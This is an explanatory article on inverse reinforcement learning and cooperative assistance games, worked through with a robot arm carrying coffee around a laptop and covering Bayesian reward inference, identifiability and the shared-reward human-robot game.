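# Inverse reinforcement learning with a human who responds as the robot acts

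## A robot that must work out what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring, from someone's behaviour, what that person is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a goal in the form of a numerical reward, and the machine searches for behaviour that maximises it. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and asks which reward would explain it. Early work assumed that a robot watches a person do a task and acts later on its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the human and the robot are both scored by the human's reward, which only the human knows. The robot therefore has to act before it knows what the person wants, and the person can respond while it acts.

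They offered the game as a formal statement of value alignment, the problem of giving a machine objectives that match those of the people around it. They were thinking of near-term uses, such as self-driving cars and personal assistants, and of the long-term relationship between people and AI. A much smaller example is enough to introduce the ideas.

### A cup of coffee and a laptop

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to a table. The straight route passes over a laptop. The person sitting nearby would rather it did not, but nobody has told the arm. The example comes from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), which reports a simulation of the task and a version run with volunteers and a real seven-jointed arm.

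The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the arm, it is the positions and velocities of the joints. An *action* is what the arm does at one instant, which here is the torques its motors apply. The person has actions too. A push on the arm adds torques to those from the motors, and the arm moves under their sum. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, including states the arm reaches only after something has knocked it off its planned route.

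A *reward function* gives each state and action a number saying how good it is for the person. Losey and colleagues build theirs out of *features*, measurable properties of the behaviour such as the length of the path, the height of the cup above the table, or closeness to the laptop:

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

Here φ is the list of features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and θ is the matching list of weights, called the *reward parameters*. The last term, in which λ is a positive constant, subtracts a penalty for every push u_h that the person has to give, because an arm that needs steering to do the job properly is not much help. A person who minds about the laptop and one who does not differ only in θ.

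Rewards add up over time, and many models *discount* later ones by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a spill ten steps away counts about a third as much as a spill now. Discounting hardly matters for a movement that takes fifteen seconds, and Losey and colleagues sum the features along the path without discounting when they plan a route.

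The weights determine the route. Suppose everyone gives path length a weight of −1. A person who does not mind gives the laptop feature a weight of 0, and a person who minds gives it −1.

| Route | Length | Time over the laptop | Reward if the person does not mind | Reward if the person minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Detour | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The arm should go straight for one person and around for the other. The motors, table and cup are the same in both cases, and the right path depends on one unknown number.

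A reward function is often far shorter than a description of the behaviour it calls for. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the four inventors of the human-robot game, gives the example of backgammon. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he notes that a reward of zero until the end of the game, and then a number between −192 and +192, defines the whole task. The value of a position in the middle of a game depends on every roll of the dice still to come, and no rule that short gives it.

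### Why a hand-written reward fails

Even when a reward is short, as it is for the arm, a designer can write down the wrong one. The standard example is a vacuum cleaner. Suppose a designer rewards a cleaning robot for the dirt it picks up. A clean floor then earns nothing, and as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues retell the example, the best policy is to dump and clean up the same dirt over and over. In an older version, from a footnote in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), the machine brings in a load of dirt each morning. In both versions the machine works properly, but the designer wanted a clean floor and rewarded something else. Russell and Norvig give the likely reason, which is that weighing dirt is easier than measuring how clean a floor is.

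The coffee arm goes wrong in a more ordinary way. Its reward depends only on path length, which reflects the person's wish to have the coffee soon but ignores the laptop. A designer could add a laptop term at the factory but would still have to choose its weight. No fixed weight would suit everyone who sits beside the arm because, as Losey and colleagues point out, the right weights differ between people, and for one person from task to task and even from day to day.

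The worry is older than robots of this kind. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory whose program maximises productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that anyone who uses such a machine should first make certain that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire".

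Wiener limited this warning to machines that we cannot efficiently interfere with once they start, because they act so fast and irrevocably that we lack the information to step in before they finish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Russell both quote the sentence without the clause about speed. That clause is the most useful part for the present subject, because a wrong purpose at the start need not be final when a person can see what a machine is doing and still has time to act. Wiener also expected cooperation between two agencies to disappoint if one had only partly conveyed their common purpose to the other.

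Russell proposes a machine whose fixed aim is to serve human values. It starts out uncertain what those values are and learns about them from the choices people make, so a designer doesn't have to specify the purpose correctly in advance. Russell writes that this uncertainty "in a way" sidesteps Wiener's problem. The qualification is fair because the designer of the coffee arm no longer has to choose the weights but still has to supply the features. If the arm has no way of measuring closeness to a laptop, it cannot represent a preference about it.

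### Acting on an estimate and revising it

If the arm knew θ, it would face a Markov decision process, in which it sees the whole state and the best action depends on that state alone. When θ is unknown, the arm cannot see part of the state, and the problem becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence. In a POMDP, the machine receives observations that depend on the *hidden state*, and it keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over what the hidden part might be. In the POMDP that Losey and colleagues set up, the arm knows its own position and velocity exactly, θ is the only hidden part, and the person's pushes are the observations.

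The invented numbers can show a belief at work. Suppose the arm begins with a probability of 0.10 that the person minds about the laptop. The straight route then has an expected reward of −0.54 and the detour −0.70, so the arm sets off in a straight line. Early on, the person pushes it sideways. Say that someone who minds would push at this point with probability 0.6, and that someone who does not mind would bump the arm by accident with probability 0.05. Bayes' rule weighs the two explanations:

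$$P(\text{minds} \mid \text{push}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.6}{0.10 \times 0.6 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.57$$

The expected reward of going straight drops to about −0.73, which is lower than the detour's, so the arm goes around. The robot is still far from certain that the person minds, but this is now likely enough to justify the longer path.

The update depends on the gap between 0.6 and 0.05, which reflects the assumption that people push for reasons. Most robots that share space with people don't make this assumption. They usually use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring, as Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) explains. The arm gives way under a push, which keeps the person safe, and returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go. This amounts to treating a push as equally probable whatever the person wants. With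 0.05 in both places, the formula gives 0.10 again, so the arm learns nothing however long the person holds the cup away from the laptop.

An arm that learns plans the best route under its current estimate of θ and starts to follow it. If the person pushes, the arm treats the push as a *correction*, a change that the person makes to its behaviour while it acts, and works out which route the person seems to prefer. It compares the features of that route with those of its own, updates its estimate of θ, plans again, and carries on with the same cup. Losey and colleagues repeat this cycle at every time step. They have the arm revise the reward instead of merely copying the new path so that a person who has pulled it closer to one table should not have to do so again at the next.

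Their method makes two simplifications. First, the arm acts on its current best guess and never acts in order to learn more, whereas a full solution of the POMDP could have it slow down before reaching the laptop to give the person time to react. Second, the arm learns only from pushes, so its estimate stays the same when nobody pushes it. Under Bayes' rule, the absence of a push is also evidence. If the person in the example had let the cup go by, the probability that they minded should have fallen from 0.10 to about 0.04.

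### From watching to helping

The idea of recovering a reward from behaviour goes back to Russell's three-page extended abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He reasoned, as he later put it, that if a reward function can define a task concisely, then inferring one can explain behaviour concisely. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for the problem. They also found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that has remained in the field.

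*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) starts from the helper's side. In its model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. An assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may choose to do nothing. Its objective is to maximise total reward measured from the person's point of view. The coffee arm faces much of the same problem, since it sees the person's actions but not their purpose, and has to start helping before that purpose is clear.

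Fern and colleagues, however, model the user as a fixed policy that depends only on the current state and the goal. They note that richer user models would fit their framework, but the user in this one cannot adjust when the assistant misunderstands the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this as the key difference from their own work. They count the hidden-goal model as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which θ encodes a particular goal, but they treat the human as a second decision-maker rather than part of the environment. A human who shares in the outcome and can see what the robot does has a reason to teach it.

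They also criticized existing inverse reinforcement learning. Taken literally, the method has a robot adopt the reward it infers, so a robot that watches its owner get coffee every morning will end up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the person's reward the robot's objective and letting the robot learn what that reward is. The harder problem is that the method assumes the person does the task efficiently and ignores the robot, which rules out explaining, demonstrating and answering questions.

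Losey and colleagues call the cooperative game the most general formulation of what happens when a person pushes a robot, since solving it would yield the best behaviour for both. Their own arm solves a smaller problem, which assumes a rule for how people push. Both problems raise the same questions. How does a push, or any other behaviour, reveal a reward when many rewards would explain it? How can a person correct a robot that is already moving, and what should the robot do differently afterwards? What would the arm have learned if nobody had touched it and it had received only a score once the cup was on the table?

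## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

An observer watches someone carry a cup around a laptop and knows where any other movement would have taken the cup. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell gave a condition that a reward must meet to explain such behaviour, and a computer can check whether a reward meets it.

### The condition for an optimal policy

Suppose there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. Write a₁ for the action that the person takes in each state. For any action a, let P_a be the table of probabilities with which a leads from each state to each other one. The person's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

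$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

I is the identity matrix, and ⪰ means that the inequality holds in every state. The term (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the discounted reward the person collects from there if they keep behaving as observed. Multiplying these values by P_{a₁} gives the expected value after the observed action, and multiplying them by P_a gives the expected value after the alternative. The condition therefore excludes any reward under which the person would gain by doing something else once and then returning to their usual behaviour.

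For example, a cup might have two available actions, one that moves it to a clear part of the table and one that moves it above the laptop, and it stays where it arrives. If the observed action moves it to the clear part, the condition reduces to a single inequality, R(clear) ≥ R(laptop). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 100 and 0, or 0 and −1.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequality, because R = 0 makes the left-hand side zero whatever the matrices contain, and only values below zero are ruled out. The zero reward is therefore a possible answer for any behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out. Someone who wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so whatever they do is optimal.

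Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule for choosing one reward. They chose the one under which the observed action is better than the next best by the widest margin, with a cap on the size of any reward. They also penalised the total size of the rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero. A standard linear program finds this solution quickly.

At the fork, with γ = 0.9, each unit of difference between the two rewards adds 10 to the margin. If the penalty is below 10 per unit, the program gives the clear table the highest reward the cap allows and the laptop the lowest. If the penalty is above 10, it returns the zero reward. The person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the cap and the penalty alone determine the size of the inferred rewards.

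For larger problems, the program treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and infers the weights from a sample of demonstrated routes. It starts with a random policy and finds weights that give the demonstrated routes a higher reward than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies used for comparison, and repeats.

Inconsistent behaviour is a bigger difficulty. Suppose someone goes around the laptop nine times and over it once. Applied strictly, the condition now requires both actions to be optimal, so R(clear) = R(laptop), and the observer must conclude that the person has no preference between them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field and its counterpart in econometrics, relays a similar criticism from 2010 that margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative,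 while people's behaviour is rarely that consistent.

### Bayes' rule for people who make mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), dropped the search for a single reward. Their observer keeps a belief over rewards and updates it with each action. This requires a probability for every action under every candidate reward, including actions that would be mistakes. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model:

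$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}$$

Q_θ(s, a) is the total reward that someone with reward parameters θ would collect by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior probability of θ by the probability of each observed action:

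$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)$$

Round numbers make the update easy to follow. Suppose the person has one of two rewards. Under "avoid the laptop", the detour is worth 2 and the direct route 0. Under "shortest path", the detour is worth 0 and the direct route 1. The observer starts with even odds, takes β to be 1, and sees one detour. Someone who wants to avoid the laptop would take it with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, and someone who wants the shortest path with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. So

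$$P(\text{avoid} \mid \text{detour}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.77$$

A second detour multiplies the odds by the same factor of about 3.3 and lifts the probability to 0.91. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Chance of a detour under "avoid the laptop" | Chance of a detour under "shortest path" | Belief in "avoid" after one detour | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
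| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.047 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so the observer learns nothing from any number of trips. At β = 3 one detour is nearly conclusive. As β grows without limit, the model approaches Ng and Russell's assumption that the person never makes a mistake.

To act, a robot needs a policy as well as a belief. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for the average reward under the belief has the smallest expected loss. After one detour, the arm's average reward is about 1.53 for going around and 0.23 for going straight, so it goes around. It would also have gone around at even odds, when the averages were 1 and 0.5, because in this example the laptop matters more to one person than speed does to the other. The proof assumes that the belief stays fixed while the robot acts,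 so it leaves out the value of acting in order to learn.

Ramachandran and Amir suggested a prior that peaks at zero for tasks in which most states hardly matter, and one with peaks at high and low rewards for tasks with a few definite goals. They also showed that when the observer knows the whole policy and the policy is optimal, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Ng and Russell's penalty on rewards is therefore equivalent to a prior belief. Because the observer's belief after seeing the behaviour often has several separate peaks, Ramachandran and Amir used its mean rather than its highest point. They tested their method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect simulated agent, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method came closer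 to the true reward than Ng and Russell's, and its policies lost less reward.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar formula from another starting point. Their observer records the average features of the demonstrated routes, such as how long they are and how much time they spend over the laptop. Many probability distributions over routes have those averages. The observer picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes least beyond the averages themselves. When each movement has a predictable result, this gives

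$$P(\text{route} \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \phi(\text{route})}}{\sum_{\text{routes}} e^{\theta \cdot \phi(\text{route})}}$$

where φ(route) adds up the features along the route. To find θ, the observer compares the features of the demonstrations with those the model predicts. If the model spends too much time over the laptop, the laptop weight goes down, and the adjustments continue until the averages match.

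With two routes and a single choice, the maximum-entropy model is the same as the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The models differ when one choice follows another. Suppose turning left leads to one route, turning right leads to a second fork with two more, and all three routes are equally good. The Boltzmann model compares the options at each fork. Left and right are equally good, so it gives the left route a probability of 1/2 and each of the other two 1/4. The maximum-entropy model compares whole routes and gives each a probability of 1/3.

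The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models can disagree about which way someone will probably turn. Suppose the left route is worth 1 and two routes on the right are each worth 0.9. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts a left turn 52% of the time. The maximum-entropy model predicts a right turn 64% of the time, because there are two decent routes that way. An observer who uses the wrong model will misinterpret what the person's turns show about their values.

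### What behaviour leaves open

In the coffee example, the detour is 0.2 longer than the straight route and spends 0.4 less time over the laptop. If a person takes the detour nine times in ten, the maximum-entropy model fits this exactly when the detour's reward is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Weights of −1 on length and −6 on the laptop produce that difference. So do weights of +11 on length and 0 on the laptop, which would mean that the person likes long routes and doesn't care about the laptop.

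Observing more trips across the same table will never distinguish these two people. A prior can, since few people like their coffee to arrive late, but then the conclusion comes from the prior rather than from the observed trips. Observing trips across a second table would also distinguish them, for instance if the shorter route there misses the laptop.

Behaviour also doesn't determine the scale of the reward. In the Boltzmann model, β and Q appear only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. The scale matters to a robot that averages over several possible rewards, but not to one that has settled on a single reward, because rescaling that reward doesn't change which route is best. Suppose that under "shortest path" the direct route is worth 10, and that a person with this reward has a β of 0.1. They behave like the earlier person with a value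 of 1 and a β of 1, and one detour still leaves the belief at 0.77. But the average reward of going straight is now about 2.3 instead of 0.23, so the robot drives over the laptop.

A less obvious ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

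The added terms cancel along a route, except for those at the two ends. Let Φ be 10 above the laptop and 0 everywhere else, and suppose the person does not discount. The new reward is 10 higher than the original when the cup enters the space above the laptop and 10 lower when it leaves. Every route to the far side of the table has the same total reward as before, so a person with the new reward would behave exactly like a person with the original one.

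A robot that learned the shaped reward could still behave badly. If it plans with γ = 0.9 and takes four steps to cross the laptop, it gains 10 on entry and later loses only about 6.6 in present value. The net gain of 3.4 exceeds the 2 that the detour is worth, so the robot now seeks out the laptop.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general theorem that, for people who follow the maximum-entropy model, behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to such a potential. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also gives no information about the rewards of things the person never does.

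Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward under the three usual models of the person: optimal, Boltzmann-rational, and a version of maximum entropy for movements with uncertain results. They include rewards that depend on how a movement turns out, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose that lifting the cup over a cable spills it one time in ten. A reward of −10 for a spill and a reward of −1 for every crossing have the same average, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the arm is then fitted with a steadier gripper that spills one time in a hundred, the average reward for a crossing becomes −0.1 under the first but stays at −1 under the second.

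Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and whether this ambiguity matters depends on where the robot will use the reward. If the robot stays in the environment where it learned, and the person really is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum-entropy model, the ambiguity is harmless because every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order. If the person is perfectly optimal, behaviour reveals only which policies are best and usually nothing about how the rest compare. Occasional mistakes help show how the rest compare, because people make them more often when they lose less reward by doing so.

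No such guarantee holds once the environment or the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, on which a small distance guarantees little regret. They prove that two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be at distance 1 under the new conditions, however small the change. This is the worst case over all possible reward functions. A robot whose reward is a weighted sum of a few features cannot represent most potentials, so it can go wrong in far fewer ways, provided its features include those that matter to the person.

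A cautious robot can plan without determining which reward is correct. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep every reward that fits the evidence and choose the option that does best under the least favourable one. Their algorithm addresses only the question of which of two policies the person would prefer.

### Telling goals from mistakes

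The methods described so far assume a model of the person and infer only the reward. An observer who doesn't know how people err has to infer both together, which is much harder. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

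Someone who always carries the cup around the laptop might be a competent planner who wants to protect the laptop. They might instead be a perverse planner who wants coffee on the keyboard but reliably does the opposite of what would put it there. In the Boltzmann model, changing the sign of both β and the reward turns the first person into the second and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The person might also want nothing in particular and go around the laptop from habit.

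Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones, because some of these are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. One treats the person as a perfect planner whose only wish is to do exactly what they do. This reward restates the behaviour, so describing it takes almost no information beyond the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation has to describe both what the person wants and how they fall short of it, which may well take longer. More data would not rule out the absurd explanations, since they fit all of it.

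The theorem allows for assumptions that do not come from the behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes one way to get them, which is to watch people do tasks whose rewards are already known. One project it cites estimated drivers' skill by assuming that they did not want to hit obstacles. Under that assumption, a collision counts as a mistake, and the observer can learn how often a driver makes mistakes. The method then assumes that people err in much the same way when their goals are unknown.

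### How wrong the model of the person can be

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, and Skalse and Abate found that the effect of an error on the inferred reward depends strongly on the kind of error. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee of inferring a correct reward if the human departs from optimality at all. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong β still recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because the error only rescales the reward.

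This holds for an observer who has unlimited data and can choose rewards of any size. The two-reward example shows why the second condition matters. A person who wants to avoid the laptop, but is so erratic that their true β is 0.3, detours about 65% of the time. An arm that assumes β = 3 treats each direct trip as about twice as strong evidence as a detour, because someone that reliable would rarely take the direct route if they wanted to avoid the laptop. Over many trips, the arm becomes certain that the person wants the shortest path. If it could also consider a reward one-tenth the size of "avoid the laptop", that reward would fit the person's behaviour perfectly.

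*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in small grid worlds with demonstrators who ranged from random to optimal. When demonstrations were few, the method did best if the assumed reliability, β, was lower than the demonstrator's actual reliability. In general, a slight underestimate of β did less harm than an overestimate.

Errors in the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are more serious in theory. Skalse and Abate proved that, under all three usual models, even a tiny error in either can leave the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated. This is a problem because researchers often pick the discount factor for convenience, and psychologists have collected much evidence that people do not discount by a constant factor per step.

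These are again worst cases, which show that a small error can be disastrous but not how often it is. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a wrong model of the person caused large errors and a better model reduced them. That is some reason to think that improving the models is worthwhile in practice, even without a guarantee.

### Learning from surprises over many tasks

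Several different tasks might reveal a reward that one task cannot. Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), consider a robot that serves the same person through a long series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as for parking the car. The person also has unwritten preferences that apply to every task, such as not blocking the neighbours' cars. The robot knows how each environment works and tries to maximise the sum of the task's reward and the reward for meeting these preferences.

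Suppose first that the robot can design the tasks. Amin and colleagues give the person a choice in each state between staying there and moving to a reference state whose total reward is zero. The robot adds a known reward for staying. If the person stays, their own reward for that state plus the added reward is at least zero, and if they leave, the sum is at most zero. By adjusting the added reward after each demonstration, the robot can halve the range of possible rewards for every state at once. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine each of them to within 0.01. The number of demonstrations needed grows only as log(1/ε), where ε is the desired accuracy. The added rewards also fix the scale, because the person compares their own reward with a known amount. The only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every state, which never affects behaviour.

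In the more realistic version, the tasks may arrive in any order, even the least helpful one. The robot proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε. The robot keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of reward parameters, that contains every θ not yet ruled out, and it acts on the θ at the centre. From each demonstration, the robot learns which side of a plane through the centre contains the true θ. It discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

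Each surprise shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion, and the region close to the true θ always survives. So the surprises must run out. With d reward parameters, the number is at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

which grows roughly as d² log(d/ε). For an arm with three features and a tolerance of 0.1, on the scale that the proof uses, this comes to about 100. Amin and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid a number of surprises that grows as d log(1/ε) in the worst case, so their algorithm is within roughly a factor of d of the best possible.

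The bound limits the robot's mistakes but does not guarantee that the robot ever learns θ. If the same task comes up every day, the robot copies the first demonstration and never finds out whether the person dislikes laptops near coffee or likes long routes, but it doesn't need to know this for that task. If the two explanations imply different actions on a later task, the robot may guess wrong, and the person's response then rules one out.

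Another version is closer to a correction in mid-task. The person watches a single run, objects when the robot takes a clearly bad action, and demonstrates what to do from that state, because a new demonstration from the beginning might never reach it. Single runs are noisy, so the robot collects a batch of them before each update, and the bound on mistakes grows by a further factor of about 1/ε².

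All these bounds assume that the person notices every serious error and then demonstrates perfectly. This is the optimal model, which Skalse and Abate found tolerates no error. One careless demonstration can make the robot discard the half of the ellipsoid that contains the true θ.

Later work allows the person's choices to be noisier. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that if the person follows the maximum-entropy model, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolve the ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to give the most new information about the reward. The remaining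 loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. If the method assumes the wrong β, the loss increases only in proportion to how far the person is from optimal under the assumed model, which is much milder than the worst cases above.

In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing environments this way from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The method often picked unsolvable mazes, in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered evenly around these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. Villin and colleagues tested only small environments with linear rewards. The method also cannot learn a part of the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in any of the available environments, however many demonstrations it gets.

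A robot that works beside a person can vary the person's environment without a laboratory, because the robot's own behaviour is part of that environment. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives the example of a maze in which the robot unlocks doors and only the person knows where the target is. The robot announces which doors it will unlock, and the person chooses a path accordingly. Each set of unlocked doors makes a new maze, and a reward remains a candidate only if it satisfies Ng and Russell's condition in every maze. The robot can therefore choose doors partly to learn more about the reward from the person's path.

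A person who adapts to the robot violates Ramachandran and Amir's assumption that the person follows a fixed policy. The person may even choose a path they would never take alone in order to correct the robot.

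## A game in which human and robot share one reward

Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A person with a full jar doesn't open the cupboard where the backup supplies are, and a careful one doesn't leave the pot on the heating plate too long, so a robot that only watches them never learns what to do when the jar is empty or the pot has been left on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the person should explain the steps and show the robot what to do in these cases. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol is for and try making a cup, even if its first attempts are bad. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes an efficient person and a passive robot, so it doesn't model this teaching, questioning or practice.

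Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats the person and the robot as players in one game, which allows the person to teach the robot. Both aim to maximize the person's reward, so the robot tries to get coffee for the person, not for itself.

### The parts of the game

A CIRL game has two players who always receive the same payoff. Later papers often call it an *assistance game*. The table lists the game's parts, using a version of the coffee example in which the person and the arm each carry a cup across the table.

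| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | Where the arm, the cups and the laptop are |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Taking the detour or the direct route, and for the arm also waiting |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Where the cups end up |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters | "Avoid the laptop" and "shortest path" |
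| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | For each cup, 2 for a detour under "avoid the laptop", 1 for the direct route under "shortest path", and otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | The joint probability of each starting state and θ | 0.3 for "avoid the laptop" |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

The reward parameters need not be weights on features. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a programming example in which θ is a set of tests that the finished code should pass.

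Before play begins, the starting state and θ are drawn from P₀, and θ stays fixed throughout the game. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. In each timestep, both players see the current state, and each chooses an action without knowing the other's choice. Both then receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) and see which action the other took, and the world moves to a new state with the probabilities in T.

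"Receiving" a reward means only that it counts towards the player's score, and the robot doesn't have to see it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's policy as a function of the states and actions so far, and the human's policy as a function of the same history and θ, so neither policy takes past rewards as input. If the arm could read its score, it could learn θ from a single trip along the direct route, which earns 1 from one kind of person and 0 from the other. Without the score, it has to learn θ from what the person does.

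An optimal pair of policies is one that maximises the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_{H,t}, a_{R,t}; \theta)\right]$$

where the average covers every θ and starting state that P₀ allows, as well as the chance element in T.

Because the human and robot choose at the same moment, a push from the human can change what the robot does only from the next timestep. In later versions of the game, they take turns. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets the human see the robot's action before choosing, since people can usually predict what a robot is about to do once it starts to move. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first and the robot responds within the same timestep.

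One conference reviewer of the submission by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it strange that both players should know the distribution of θ, reasoning that the human simply chooses a goal. The reviewer suggested treating P₀ as the robot's prior belief. That is a natural reading, but the human still has to know this prior, because judging how much to show the robot requires knowing what it already believes.

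### A reason to learn and a reason to teach

Economists study a similar relationship, between an employer and an employee, as the principal–agent problem. The employee has their own interests, so the employer has to design pay that gives them a reason to do what the employer wants. A robot has no such interests, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. The only obstacle to programming it with the right reward is that its designers can't write that reward down. The CIRL game therefore has no bonus for teaching or learning. Each player teaches or learns when doing so raises their shared reward.

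The arm's decision about when to leave illustrates this for the robot. If it leaves at once, the detour has an expected reward of 0.3 × 2 = 0.60 and the direct route 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, so the arm goes direct and earns 0.70 on average. It can instead wait while the person carries the first cup. We assume for now that the person ignores the arm and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. They take the detour with probability 0.88 if they want to avoid the laptop and 0.27 if they want the shortest path.

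| The person's route | Probability | Arm's belief in "avoid" afterwards | Arm's best route | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.45 | 0.58 | Detour | 1.17 |
| Direct | 0.55 | 0.07 | Direct | 0.93 |

The two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, average about 1.04, so waiting adds 0.34. An arm that knew θ would average 1.30, so watching one trip provides more than half the benefit of full knowledge. If waiting delays the cup by one timestep, the 1.04 is multiplied by γ, and waiting is still better as long as γ is above about 0.67.

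Watching the person doesn't help the arm if it would take the same route whatever the person did. With these payoffs, that happens when the prior for "avoid the laptop" is below about 0.13 or above about 0.75. Between those values, an optimal arm will accept some delay to learn, even if it isn't separately instructed to gather information. The arm that Losey and colleagues built acts on its best guess at every moment, so it would leave at once.

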